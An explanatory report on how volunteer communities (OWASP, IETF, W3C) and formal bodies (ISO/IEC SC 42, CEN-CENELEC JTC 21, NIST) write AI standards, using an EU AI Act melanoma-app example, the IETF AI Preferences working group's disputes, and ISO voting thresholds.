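# Volunteer Communities and Formal Bodies in AI Safety Standard-Setting

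## What standards bodies are and how a voluntary document comes to bind

Technical standards are published documents that set out agreed requirements, methods or guidance for making, testing or running something. Two kinds of organisation write them for artificial intelligence. Volunteer communities draft in the open, and their members join as individuals, not as appointees of a state or national body. Formal bodies get their standard-setting role from national membership, legal recognition or a government mandate. Standards from either kind are voluntary until a law, a contract or a court makes them binding.

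Suppose a company wants to sell an app in the European Union that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a skin cancer. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, would probably class the app as high-risk, because it is a medical device that needs a third-party check before sale. The company would then have to show that it tested the app adequately. Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". Article 9, in the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Neither article names a metric or a threshold.

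The choice of metric matters a great deal. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses a skin cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. If two people in every thousand had melanoma, a program that always answered "no melanoma" would also be 99.8% accurate, but it would never find a cancer. Statistical accuracy also gives a missed cancer the same weight as a false alarm over a harmless mole. The company may choose a better metric, but it must list and justify its metrics in the technical documentation, and it risks a fine of up to €15 million if it fails to meet the high-risk requirements.

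EU lawmakers left this gap on purpose. For product safety, they usually set in law the results a product must achieve and leave the technical detail to standards. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are drafting one on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to explain how to select, measure and document metrics, but to let the company decide what error rate is acceptable. The standard is also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard of this type for the Act, on quality management. The delay is one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, which will now apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

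### What counts as a standard

The strictest definitions of a standard depend on who approved the document. Electropedia's *standard* (2013) gives the definition that the big international bodies use: a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" for common and repeated use. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) goes further and names the bodies it recognises. At world level, these are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union. At European level, they are CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications institute ETSI, and at national level, the bodies that each member state notifies. Under that definition, a document approved only by a volunteer community is not a standard, however many engineers follow it.

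Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, quotes a far looser definition, "a variety of rules and norms in everyday use", which would include unwritten habits. A usable definition between the two is a published document of agreed requirements, methods or guidance that is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. This leaves open whether approval by a recognised body makes a document better.

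### Four kinds of document

Management-system requirements cover how an organisation runs itself, such as who is responsible for what, which records staff keep, and how they deal with faults after a sale. EN 18286, the only finished standard for the AI Act, sets requirements of this kind. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining a quality management system at any organisation, in any sector, that provides AI systems. An auditor can check much of this from paperwork and interviews, without running the AI system.

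The melanoma company lacks a test method, which specifies how to measure a property so that two laboratories working separately get comparable results. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains why this is hard for AI. The same model can give different outputs for the same input, and a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. The paper proposes that general standards define the methods and that standards for each sector, such as health or rail, set the pass marks.

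Threat and control catalogues list the ways an attacker or an accident can make a system fail, with countermeasures for each. Security testers use them as lists of things to try. Technical protocols and data formats are rules for how machines exchange information. CycloneDX, for example, is a format for a "bill of materials", meaning a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. It now covers AI components too. Failure to comply with a protocol tends to show quickly, because the other machine cannot read the message.

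Fort sorts standards differently, with a separate category for terminology and none for threat catalogues. Fort also found in 2024 that standards bodies had worked mostly on terminology and were starting to turn to management, and that measurement and product testing needed more work. So the company's problem falls in the part of the field that had the fewest documents.

### The six bodies

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a US software security charity that began in 2001. OWASP's *Impact Report 2025* (2025) lists 5,220 memberships and 84 corporate supporters, and the members elect its board of seven. It took in $4.59 million in 2025, with 74% coming from conferences and about 5% from individual membership, according to OWASP's *Profit and Loss* (2026). Conference sponsorship and corporate supporters' payments together made up roughly half of all income, so companies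 fund much of its work. Its main AI documents are catalogues: a top ten of risks for applications built on large language models, and the AI Exchange, a larger collection of threats and controls.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocols the internet runs on. It has no members; anyone may sign up to a working group's mailing list, and the IETF regards all participants as volunteers. The Internet Society, a charity, wholly owns the IETF's administrative company and gives it money every year, according to the society's *About the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF)* page. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group on AI preferences, to give websites a common way to signal whether AI developers may use their content.

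The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a US non-profit, sets standards for the web. Its members are companies, universities and public agencies, whose dues supply most of its income. It also hosts community groups, which anyone can join for free, but their reports are not W3C standards. The W3C's AI work is largely on technical interfaces, such as one that lets a web page run a neural network on the user's device.

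ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) is the international committee for AI standards. According to ISO, it dates from 2017 and its secretariat is the American National Standards Institute. Its parents, ISO and IEC, are private organisations in which each country has one vote, and Fort notes that they earn money by selling standards. A national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or BSI in Britain, represents each country and appoints its experts. Outside organisations can contribute to drafts, but not vote, through an arrangement called a liaison. Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the benchmarking group MLCommons all have one. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) describes a programme ranging from basic concepts and data to trustworthiness and use cases. SC 42's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard.

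CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. It drafts the harmonised standards for the AI Act, which are European standards that the European Commission requests to support an EU law. The request covers ten areas, from risk management to cybersecurity, so the committee needs both management-system requirements and test methods. Experts apply through their national standards bodies, and EU grants pay for some of the work, according to the Commission. A separate EU programme, StandICT, has paid over €7 million to more than 900 European experts for standards work across digital technology.

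The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. Congress funds it, and it has staff instead of members. On AI, it mostly publishes voluntary guidance, most importantly the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is closest to a management-system document, but nobody certifies companies against it on NIST's behalf.

### A scale with two ends

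"Volunteer" and "formal" are the ends of a scale, and most of the six bodies fall somewhere between them. An engineer whom a cloud company sends to SC 42 is usually paid by the company, not the committee. The same engineer could write to an IETF mailing list on the same salary, and the IETF would count this as volunteering. OWASP has paid staff, and spent $1.2 million on them in 2025. W3C charges for membership like a trade association but opens its community groups to the public. NIST has the clearest public mandate of the six, yet its AI framework is no more binding on a private company than OWASP's top ten. Some people also work in both kinds of body. Rob van der Veer, for example, founded the AI Exchange and co-edits prEN 18282, the draft European security standard for the AI Act.

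| Body | Who may join | Who decides | Who pays | Is the text free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Anyone | Project leaders on content; an elected board on policy | Conference sponsors and visitors, donors, members | Yes |
| IETF | Anyone; no membership | Participants, by broad agreement, then a steering group | Internet Society, meeting fees, participants' employers | Yes |
| W3C | Paying organisations; anyone in community groups | Members and staff, after review | Members | Yes |
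| SC 42 | Experts whom national bodies appoint | National bodies, one vote each | Sales of standards, national bodies, experts' employers | Mostly no |
| JTC 21 | Experts who apply through national bodies | National bodies | National bodies, EU grants, experts' employers | Mostly no |
| NIST | Nobody joins; the public may comment | The agency | US taxpayers | Yes |

Voting rights distinguish volunteer communities from formal bodies better than pay does, which is a poor guide. Regulation 1025/2012 reserves the decision to adopt a European standard requested by the Commission for representatives of national standards bodies, so a contributor who wrote half the draft has no say in that decision without a seat in a national delegation. The price of the documents also separates the two fairly well. OWASP's *Finance* page describes all its resources as free and open to everyone, whereas iTeh Standards'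 *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a reseller's page, offers EN 18286 as a download after purchase.

### From voluntary to binding

The simplest way to make a voluntary text binding, whoever wrote it, is to put it in a contract. A bank that buys a chatbot can require the supplier to test it against OWASP's list, and the supplier must do so once both have signed. Public buyers can do much the same through procurement. In the EU, the Commission may clear specifications from outside the recognised bodies for use in public tenders, primarily so that systems work together, which suits a protocol better than a list of threats. Courts can also look to a standard when they decide whether a company took reasonable care. The EU's Court of Justice went further in *James Elliott*, where it held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, according to *The use of standards in legislation and policies*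 (2018), a discussion paper by the campaign group ECOS. A legislature can also create a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from some liability if it followed a named framework. Finally, the Commission can cite a harmonised standard, which only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI can produce, by publishing its reference in the Official Journal of the EU. Authorities then presume that whoever follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. EN 18286 gained this status on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. ISO/IEC 42001, also a management-system standard, did not, because the Commission found that its goals and definitions do not match those of the AI Act.

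### Four tests

Once a product's access to the market depends on a document, it matters who wrote it. Fort judges standard-setting by three criteria: legitimacy, responsiveness and expertise. A standards body is legitimate if the people and countries its standards affect have good reason to accept its right to set them. Legitimacy is a current concern in Europe, where Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission in November 2026 to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Responsiveness is mostly a matter of how quickly the body publishes a first version and revises it when the technology changes. Expertise means that the drafters know how AI systems fail.

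Capture is control of a rule-making process by the parties it is meant to constrain, to the public's detriment. Fort treats it as a danger to legitimacy, but it deserves its own test because a group can be open to everyone and still be captured by the firms that can afford to send staff to every meeting.

The four criteria can conflict. Fort rates a worldwide forum with SC 42's membership high on legitimacy but low on responsiveness and expertise, and gives a small club of like-minded governments the opposite ratings. These ratings are one author's judgements, and the forum's low rating for expertise looks the most doubtful, since a national body can appoint the same specialists who write for OWASP or the IETF.

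## How OWASP, the IETF and W3C write and approve documents

Anyone with an internet connection can propose text to OWASP, the IETF or a W3C community group. At OWASP, the leaders of each project decide which proposals to approve, and critics have few formal ways to stop them. The IETF and W3C put a standard through several reviews and allow appeals.

### OWASP: project leaders decide

Every OWASP document belongs to a project. A volunteer starts a project by applying to the OWASP Foundation, the charity that is OWASP's legal entity, and usually becomes its leader. The main conditions are that the project publishes under an open licence and does not promote a vendor's products. A new project starts as an "incubator" project, meaning its idea is still unproven. It can move up to "lab" status once it has produced something useful and OWASP has reviewed it. OWASP reserves "flagship" status for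 projects with strategic value to the organisation and to application security as a whole. OWASP judges the project when deciding on promotion, so nobody outside the project has to approve each new text line by line.

The Top 10 for large language model (LLM) applications began this way in May 2023, led by Steve Wilson, a software executive. Nearly 500 people joined, and more than 125 of them contributed actively. According to the introduction to the first version, they wrote up 43 threats in about a month, then cut the list to ten through several rounds of voting. Small teams rewrote each of the ten entries, and the public could comment before publication on 1 August 2023. Contributors proposed and voted on entries again for the 2025 edition, which came out in November 2024. In March 2025, OWASP gave flagship status to the wider project, by then called the GenAI Security Project.

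These votes measured the contributors' opinions, so the order of the list does not show how often each kind of attack happened. OWASP's older Top 10 for web applications relies much more on data. Eight of the ten categories in its 2021 edition came from companies' test results on real applications, and two came from a survey of practitioners. The LLM project could hardly have done the same in 2023, because few LLM applications had been in use for long. Expert opinion was a reasonable substitute, though the experts had selected themselves.

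Matteo Meucci and Marco Morana led OWASP's AI Testing Guide, which sets out tests for AI systems. Meucci had earlier led OWASP's guide to testing web applications. Contributors worked on the draft in public on GitHub, and the project released the first version in November 2025. The guide does not rank its tests, so contributors did not have to vote on an order.

Project leaders can block a text at OWASP, because they choose which contributions to accept. The foundation's elected board can act against a project that breaks the rules on licensing, conduct or vendor neutrality. But OWASP has no body that hears technical appeals, for example from someone who thinks the Top 10 ranks a risk too low. The licence allows a dissatisfied contributor to copy the text and publish a rival version, as long as it credits the original and carries the same licence.

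Public pressure can still change a document. In April 2017 the leaders of OWASP's web Top 10 published a draft with a new entry on "insufficient attack protection". Critics objected on blogs and at meetings that the entry favoured a kind of product that one of its backers sold. No rule obliged anyone to answer them, but the leaders handed the project over to others, who dropped the entry and published the final list that November.

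### The IETF: seven steps to a standard

The IETF publishes its standards as RFCs, short for "Request for Comments", a name that survives from the early days of the network. An RFC usually goes through these steps:

1. Someone proposes the work, often at an open session known as a "birds of a feather" meeting. Participants discuss whether the problem is clear and whether enough people would work on it.
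2. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) approves a charter for a working group, after asking the public for comments. The IESG consists of about fifteen experienced participants, most of whom oversee one area of the IETF's work as "area directors". The charter says what the group must produce and what it must leave alone.
3. Someone writes an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months unless a new version replaces it. Anyone may submit one. If the working group agrees to build on the draft, it "adopts" the text, and from then on the editors must write what the group agrees on, even where they personally disagree.
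4. When the chairs think the draft is finished, they issue a working-group last call, which asks participants for any remaining objections.
5. The responsible area director reviews the draft, and the IESG then issues a second last call to the whole IETF. For a working group's draft this lasts at least two weeks.
6. The IESG ballots on the draft. Any area director can enter a "Discuss", which holds up the text until its authors have dealt with the problem or the director withdraws it. Area directors are supposed to use it for serious flaws, not matters of taste.
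7. The RFC Editor prepares the text and publishes it. A new standard starts out as a "Proposed Standard", and can become a full "Internet Standard" after people have used it successfully.

Anyone who thinks a working group ignored their views, or made a choice that endangers the quality of the result, can appeal within two months of the decision they object to. They go first to the chairs, then to the area director, then to the IESG, and then to the Internet Architecture Board, a separate committee that oversees the IETF's technical direction. If they think the rules themselves are unfair, they can go on to the trustees of the Internet Society. OWASP has no comparable appeals process.

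### Why the IETF does not count heads

An IETF working group decides by rough consensus. The IETF's rules for working groups set no exact threshold, but they state that 51% agreement is not enough and that 99% is better than rough. The fullest explanation is RFC 7282, *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014), by Pete Resnick, a long-time participant. It describes good practice and does not set binding rules.

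According to Resnick, a group has rough consensus when it has addressed every objection, even if it has not accommodated them all. If an engineer points out that a protocol would fail on slow connections, the group can change the protocol. It can also explain why the failure is acceptable, perhaps because few people still have such connections, and proceed over the engineer's protest. It may not ignore the point just because most people like the protocol. So a hundred people in favour and five against might not be rough consensus, if the five have found a serious flaw and nobody has answered them.

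Resnick also argues that five people in favour and a hundred against might still be rough consensus. This can happen when the hundred have all repeated an objection that the group has already answered, or have given no reason at all. The IETF also has a practical reason not to decide by majority vote. It has no members, and therefore no list of voters, so a company could win a vote by telling a few hundred employees to join a mailing list the day before.

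Chairs sometimes ask a room to hum for or against a proposal, or take a quick poll. Resnick treats the result as the start of a conversation, and says the chair should then ask the quieter side what the problem is. He also warns against horse-trading, in which participants agree to support each other's flawed ideas, because the flaws would remain.

This method gives a lot of power to the chairs, who decide whether an objection has been answered. It works best for engineering objections, because evidence can show whether a protocol fails on slow connections. It is less clear what would count as an answer to someone who objects that a standard will put them out of business.

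### W3C: community reports and Recommendations

W3C publishes both formal standards and community group reports, which look similar to outsiders but are approved very differently. A community group can start as soon as five people support it, and it can publish reports without approval from W3C's members. A report may be excellent, but its publication doesn't mean that anyone outside the group approved it.

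W3C calls its standards Recommendations. A working group writes each one under a charter that W3C's member organisations have reviewed. The group publishes working drafts, asks for wide review, for example on privacy and accessibility, and then issues a "Candidate Recommendation" to signal that developers should build the technology. Before the text can become a Recommendation, the group must show that it works in practice, typically with at least two independent implementations, and the members must also review it. A community group's report can start this process only if a working group takes it up.

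Anyone, including a non-member, can file a formal objection to a W3C decision. Staff first look for a solution that the objector can accept. If they fail, a W3C Council decides whether to uphold the objection. The Council is made up of W3C's chief executive and members of two mostly elected bodies, the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group. It aims for consensus but can vote if its members don't agree. Until 2023, W3C's director, Tim Berners-Lee, made these decisions.

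W3C member organisations can also appeal some decisions to a vote of the whole membership. They first did so in 2017, over a standard that lets browsers play copy-protected video. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wanted W3C to protect security researchers who break the copy protection to find flaws. The members voted 108 to 57 to publish the standard, with 20 abstentions, and the EFF resigned. The IETF has no such vote, so a dispute there can stay open for as long as people raise objections that the chairs think are reasonable.

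Very little of W3C's AI work concerns safety testing. The tests for the Web Neural Network API, its interface for running models on a user's device, check whether a browser implements the interface correctly, not whether the model is accurate or safe. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) compares the two organisations' AI work and finds less direct duplication than a reader might expect. W3C and the IETF offer almost no guidance to a company that wants to test a melanoma app.

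### AI Preferences: a group that could not agree

The public drafts, minutes and emails of the IETF's AI Preferences (AIPREF) working group show what happens under rough consensus when participants want incompatible things, although this group is not about safety testing either.

The group deals with a gap in robots.txt, the file in which website owners tell crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) which pages they may fetch. The file has no standard way to say what a company may do with a page afterwards, so owners name individual crawlers instead. AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), a Japanese guide for website owners, gives the example of OpenAI, which has one crawler for training (GPTBot) and another for search in ChatGPT (OAI-SearchBot). An owner can block GPTBot and allow OAI-SearchBot, but has to do the same for every other company and keep the list up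 to date.

The IESG approved AIPREF's charter on 7 January 2025, seven weeks after the IETF first listed the group as a proposal. According to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, the group must deliver a vocabulary for preferences about AI, a way to attach those preferences to content, and a method for reconciling preferences that conflict. The charter rules out technical enforcement and any auditing of AI training, so the group could only give publishers a way to state their preferences. Mark Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan chair the group. The original deadline for sending its two specifications to the IESG was 31 August 2025.

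The vocabulary is a list of uses that a publisher can allow or refuse. It has changed repeatedly:

| Date | Uses on the list |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Automated processing (covering all the rest), AI training, generative AI training, AI use, search |
| August 2025 | The same, without AI use |
| October 2025 | Foundation model production, AI output, search |
| August 2026 | AI model training, search |
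| September 2026 | AI training, AI input, search |

#### The dispute over "AI use"

"AI use" meant feeding content into a model that had finished training. It included a chatbot fetching a news article to answer a question about yesterday's election, or a tool describing the pictures on a web page to a blind reader.

Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) describes the argument in detail. Open Future, a European think tank, was not neutral, since its proposal was the basis for the vocabulary and Paul Keller, who works there, co-edits the draft. But its account sets out both positions and quotes the chairs at length.

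Supporters of the "AI use" category said publishers wanted control over this use more than most others because they expected to build businesses on it. They also pointed out that some existing standards for labelling content already covered it. Opponents said the category was far too broad. Almost any software may soon contain some AI, so a publisher who refused "AI use" could claim control over how people read, translate or convert a public web page, which copyright law has never given publishers.

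The editors replied that the preferences were not binding. They added text saying that a recipient could ignore a preference for reasons such as accessibility, research or free expression. One of their examples was a library that might ignore a refusal to make a historical web archive searchable. The opponents were not satisfied, because they feared that lawmakers would later make the preferences compulsory. They cited an EU code of practice that already refers to robots.txt. Open Future thought the opponents overstated the danger, since the code's provision covers only training.

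A design team met in London on 17 and 18 July 2025 and found the two positions irreconcilable. About 20 people could probably have settled the question with a vote, but they did not hold one, and the editors kept the category in the draft. According to the minutes in the IETF's *AI Preferences*, when the group met in Madrid a few days later, it still aimed to submit its work in August and wanted something "good enough to be shipped quickly". Opponents then asked the group on the mailing list to limit the vocabulary to training. The chairs answered that the subject was in scope because the charter explicitly covers the "use" of AI models.

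Although the "AI use" category was in scope, the chairs wrote on 8 August that they found it "difficult to see a path to consensus in the foreseeable future", and told the editors to remove the category for the time being. They did so because the disagreement was holding up everything else. They did not say that the opponents were right, but in practice the removal gave the opponents what they wanted. Open Future accepted that the decision made sense, but warned that a vocabulary without the category could fail at one of its main purposes.

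#### The last call that failed

The chairs issued the working-group last call in September 2025 expecting to finish, but they did not. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) reports that several participants raised fundamental objections to the drafts. The most important was that AI is a technique, not a purpose. Asking publishers whether others may use AI on their content is a bit like asking whether others may use the Python programming language on it. Search engines, for instance, use AI at many stages that readers never see, so refusing "AI" could remove a website from ordinary search results.

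On 23 September, area director Mike Bishop moved both deadlines by a year, to August 2026, according to the IETF's record of the group's history.

In this case, rough consensus worked much as Resnick describes. A few participants found a real flaw late in the process, and the group had to stop, although most of the text had been stable for months. Soon afterwards, the group rebuilt the vocabulary at a meeting in Zürich. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2026) describes the change as a move from input-based to output-based categories. A publisher would now state a preference about a system's outputs, such as a trained model or an answer on a screen.

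The new "AI output" category covered anything an AI-based system generated from a publisher's content and showed to its users. "Search" was a narrower form of it, in which the result had to link to the source and show only word-for-word excerpts. A newspaper could agree to appear in search results but refuse to let a chatbot summarise its articles. The chairs stressed that this was only a proposal and had no consensus.

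It did not gain one. Nottingham told the IETF's March 2026 meeting that "AI output" had looked promising in Zürich but had since drawn criticism, according to the minutes (IETF (2026)). By then the group had removed many of the contentious terms, and the chairs described their aim as a "Minimum Viable Product", a software term for the smallest version worth releasing. Nottingham also said in the March session, which ended after 25 minutes, that the group made progress at its special meetings but little between them.

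#### What a poll could settle

The group met again in Toronto for three days in April 2026. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record several polls of the room. In one, 75% wanted to drop the requirement that search excerpts be "verbatim", so that a search engine could translate an excerpt or read it aloud. In another, participants strongly preferred a definition of AI training that covers AI models in general to one limited to models with generative abilities or purposes. Some feared that the narrower definition would let a company train a model for one purpose and later use it to generate text.

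Neither poll was final. The minutes list the results as starting points, "subject to mailing list confirmation", and the group merged the new definitions into the draft but flagged them as lacking consensus.

A poll commits the group to little, as a draft published four months later shows. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), dated 19 August, drops the requirement for verbatim excerpts, as most people in the room wanted. But it defines "AI model training" to cover only models that generate synthetic content, which is closer to the narrow definition that lost in April. The new wording does address the fear of a switch in purpose, because it depends on how a company uses the model, not why it built it. This outcome is legitimate by the IETF's standards, since the losing side in a poll may still have the better argument, but people who flew to Toronto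 and won the poll may have seen it differently.

The April meeting also returned to AI use, now called "AI input". The discussion was mainly about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and feeds them to a model to improve its answer. Publishers' advocates said crawling for this purpose was replacing traditional search traffic, so small publishers got fewer visitors. They also complained of "Frankenstein recipes", in which a chatbot mixes several cooks' instructions and damages the reputation of the site it names. An opponent answered that control over what people do with information after publication conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web. Both sides had made much the same arguments the summer before.

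#### The pared-back draft

The August 2026 draft has only two categories. A website owner who wants pages to appear in search results but not to be used as training data would write "train-ai=n, search=y". If two statements about the same content conflict, the more restrictive one applies, which provides the way to reconcile preferences that the charter called for. A missing or badly written statement counts as "unknown", and the draft does not specify what a company should do in that case.

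The search category contains a compromise. A publisher who allows search also allows the search engine to train models on the content, if it uses those models and their outputs only for search as the draft defines it. This addresses the objection that modern search cannot work without AI. The category excludes summaries, so a search company could not rely on this permission to write them.

But the August draft doesn't let publishers refuse summaries either, though this was the use they and technology companies had fought over hardest. Summaries fall into neither category unless they involve training, so the publisher's preference about them is unknown.

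The August draft also dropped much of the language on exceptions. In April, some participants had wanted to keep a list of good reasons to ignore a preference, because cautious libraries and universities might otherwise obey every refusal. Others replied that the IETF should not write exceptions to what are in effect licences. The August draft states that preferences do not affect existing law, including exceptions to copyright, and that the draft does not address when a recipient should follow them. A note at the top states that the contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS" in whole or in part.

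After twenty months of work, the group had therefore narrowed the text but not settled the conflict. Publishers wanted to control what AI systems do with their work, and their opponents wanted nobody to have that control over public web pages. Rough consensus probably could not have achieved more, because no test or measurement could show that either side was mistaken. Trade negotiators would look for a bargain, perhaps more control over summaries in return for firm exceptions for libraries and disabled readers. But that is close to the horse-trading that Resnick warns engineers against, and nobody in the group could promise that companies or publishers outside it would honor the bargain.

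The method protected the minority, because a majority could not force through a category that others believed would harm disabled readers or archives, and large companies could not outvote small publishers. But it also let anyone who preferred the status quo keep it by continuing to object in good faith, which in this case benefited companies that were already using web content to answer questions.

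#### Four companies go their own way

The group missed its second deadline too. After another meeting at the end of August, it restored a third category, though this did not mean that the group had agreed on it. *「検索はOK、学習はNG」をrobots.txtに書く草案* (日高, 2026) reported on the change in mid-September, and AI観測ラボ describes the added category as AI input, meaning the use of content in AI answers.

*What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) gives the best account of where the group stood before the IETF's November meeting. Alissa Cooper, a former IETF chair, now runs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre. Cooper writes that by early November the group was close to a definition of AI training and had provisionally agreed on most of a definition of search. It was still arguing about AI use, which had gone by various names.

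By then the largest companies had stopped waiting, and on 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted his own draft, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. It lets a website refuse AI training by all participating companies with a few lines in robots.txt. The site writes an ordinary rule but puts a standard token for the purpose, such as training, where a crawler's name would normally go. AIPREF's draft on attaching preferences has a similar mechanism. According to Cooper, many existing crawlers could read Kelley's version sooner because it needs no new grammar.

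Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have all publicly committed to supporting the signal by 2027. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls this a "voluntary effort". Cooper notes that people from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic had been active in AIPREF throughout, while OpenAI had contributed very little.

Kelley's draft has no formal standing at the IETF. It is one of more than a thousand that individuals submit every year, and the working group had not considered it when the companies made their announcements. But the IETF cannot stop anyone from using a draft it hasn't approved, so if most websites adopt the signal, it could become the usual way to refuse AI training whatever the group decides.

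Kelley's draft borrows AIPREF's definition of AI training. The companies took this part, on which the group had come closest to agreement, and left out the rest. Cooper finds it notable that the signal has no equivalent for search, given that two of its supporters, Google and Microsoft, account for almost the entire web search market. They could have made it easy for website owners to allow search and refuse training in one place. The signal does not cover AI answers either.

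#### After the November meeting

AIPREF still had no published standard when the IETF's San Francisco meeting of 14 to 20 November 2026 ended. On 25 November, after participants had increasingly raised competition law, the group's chairs sent the mailing list a message on the subject, Nottingham (2026), *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns*. They wrote that the group was not the place to analyse the law, accuse companies of anticompetitive conduct or debate the structure of the market, and that anyone with a concern should take it to the IETF's lawyers. Participants may still say briefly that competition rules keep them out of a discussion, but the chairs will treat sustained argument on the subject as disruptive and moderate it.

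The chairs have a good practical reason for this ruling, because engineers on a mailing list cannot judge whether a company has broken the law. The ruling also removes from discussion much of what the participants disagree about. In March, some had complained of an imbalance of power in which a publisher who refuses AI training risks vanishing from search results. That complaint is about market structure as much as vocabulary. A publisher can still ask the group for a separate search category, but can no longer argue there at length that it needs one because of the search companies' market power.

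## How ISO, CEN-CENELEC and NIST write and approve documents

ISO and CEN-CENELEC can settle a dispute by voting, which the IETF's AI Preferences group could not do. National standards bodies cast the votes, so a company cannot change the result just by signing up more of its staff. NIST does not hold a vote; its staff write a text, ask the public for comments and decide what to publish.

### Who does what in SC 42

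SC 42 works under the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, which ISO/IEC (2026) reissued in January as the first single rulebook for both organisations. Each national body chooses whether to be a participating or an observing member of a committee. Participating members must vote on every proposal and draft and contribute to meetings. Observing members receive the documents and may comment. A participating member that misses a vote gets a reminder, and becomes an observer unless it gives a satisfactory answer within four weeks. Every national body may vote on the last two drafts of a standard, whether or not it took part in the committee.

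A national body usually works out its position in a "mirror committee", a national group that follows the work of the international one. BSI's committee ART/1 does this in Britain for both SC 42 and JTC 21, so a British engineer who objects to a draft goes to ART/1, not SC 42. The enquiry draft is the first version on which all countries vote. According to ISO, each country bases that vote on comments from people and organisations in the country. The Directives encourage a national body to abstain if its experts cannot agree.

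Working groups draft the documents. A national body or a liaison organisation must appoint each expert, and the only other people who may take part are guests whom the group invites to one or two meetings. Experts appointed by a national body speak for themselves, not for their country, so a German expert can argue for a clause that DIN later votes against.

The committee appoints a convenor to lead each working group for up to three years at a time, and can reappoint convenors without limit. A project leader manages each document, and the committee may also appoint a project editor to maintain the text. The editor has to follow the group's instructions, and so has much less power than a project leader at OWASP. The committee's chair has no vote and must set aside any national loyalty, but decides whether a draft is ready for the next stage, which can matter more than one vote among thirty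 or forty.

### From proposal to publication

Suppose DIN wants an international standard on testing software that classifies medical images, such as the melanoma app. The text would go through six stages:

1. DIN submits a new-work proposal, preferably with a first draft. The participating members normally have twelve weeks to vote. The proposal passes if two-thirds of those voting approve it and at least five of the countries in favour nominate experts to do the work. In a committee with 16 or fewer participating members, four countries are enough, but SC 42 is larger than that.
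2. The project leader and the experts write a working draft, and revise it until the working group reaches consensus.
3. National bodies get at least eight weeks to comment on a committee draft. This is their main chance to change the content. The committee has to respond to every comment, and may go through several drafts before the chair decides that the participating members have reached consensus. If the chair is in doubt, a two-thirds vote of the participating members is enough. The chair can also skip this stage when the experts already agree.
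4. All national bodies get twelve weeks to vote on the enquiry draft. They cannot make a yes vote conditional on changes, and they must give technical reasons for a no. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication.
5. If the draft passes but does need technical changes, the committee can put the revised text to a six-week vote as a final draft. Nobody can change its technical content after that. ISO and IEC keep any comments for the next revision.
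6. ISO and IEC correct remaining errors and publish the standard within six weeks.

DIN could lose control of its idea during this process. It can nominate the project leader, but the committee makes the appointment, and experts from the other countries can rewrite the draft.

### Two tests for every ballot

To be approved, an enquiry draft or final draft needs at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members to be in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes to be against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count.

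Suppose 30 participating members vote and nobody else does, with 21 in favour and 9 against. The draft has 70% support, which is more than two-thirds, but 30% of the votes are against it, so it fails. When only participating members vote, the real threshold is therefore 75%. The two-thirds rule starts to matter when other countries vote too:

| Participating members | Other countries | Participating members in favour | All votes against | Result |
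|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 yes, 9 no | None vote | 70% | 30% | Fails |
| 21 yes, 9 no | 10 yes | 70% | 22.5% | Passes |
| 19 yes, 11 no | 20 yes | 63.3% | 22% | Fails |
| 21 yes, 7 no, 2 abstain | None vote | 75% | 25% | Passes |

As the second ballot shows, the votes of ten countries that did none of the drafting can save a text that would otherwise fail. But however many such countries vote for a text, it cannot pass if too few of the participating members support it. In the last ballot, the draft's supporters only need to persuade two of the nine opponents to abstain. The effect is the same if two opponents vote no without giving technical comments.

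A draft that fails its first ballot can still be approved if national bodies change their votes. ISO/IEC 29500, a standard for Microsoft's office document formats, failed its first ballot in September 2007. According to Quality Digest, a meeting then dealt with the comments, and the national bodies had 30 days to revise their votes. In the final count, 75% of the participating members were in favour and 14% of all votes were against, so the text met both approval criteria.

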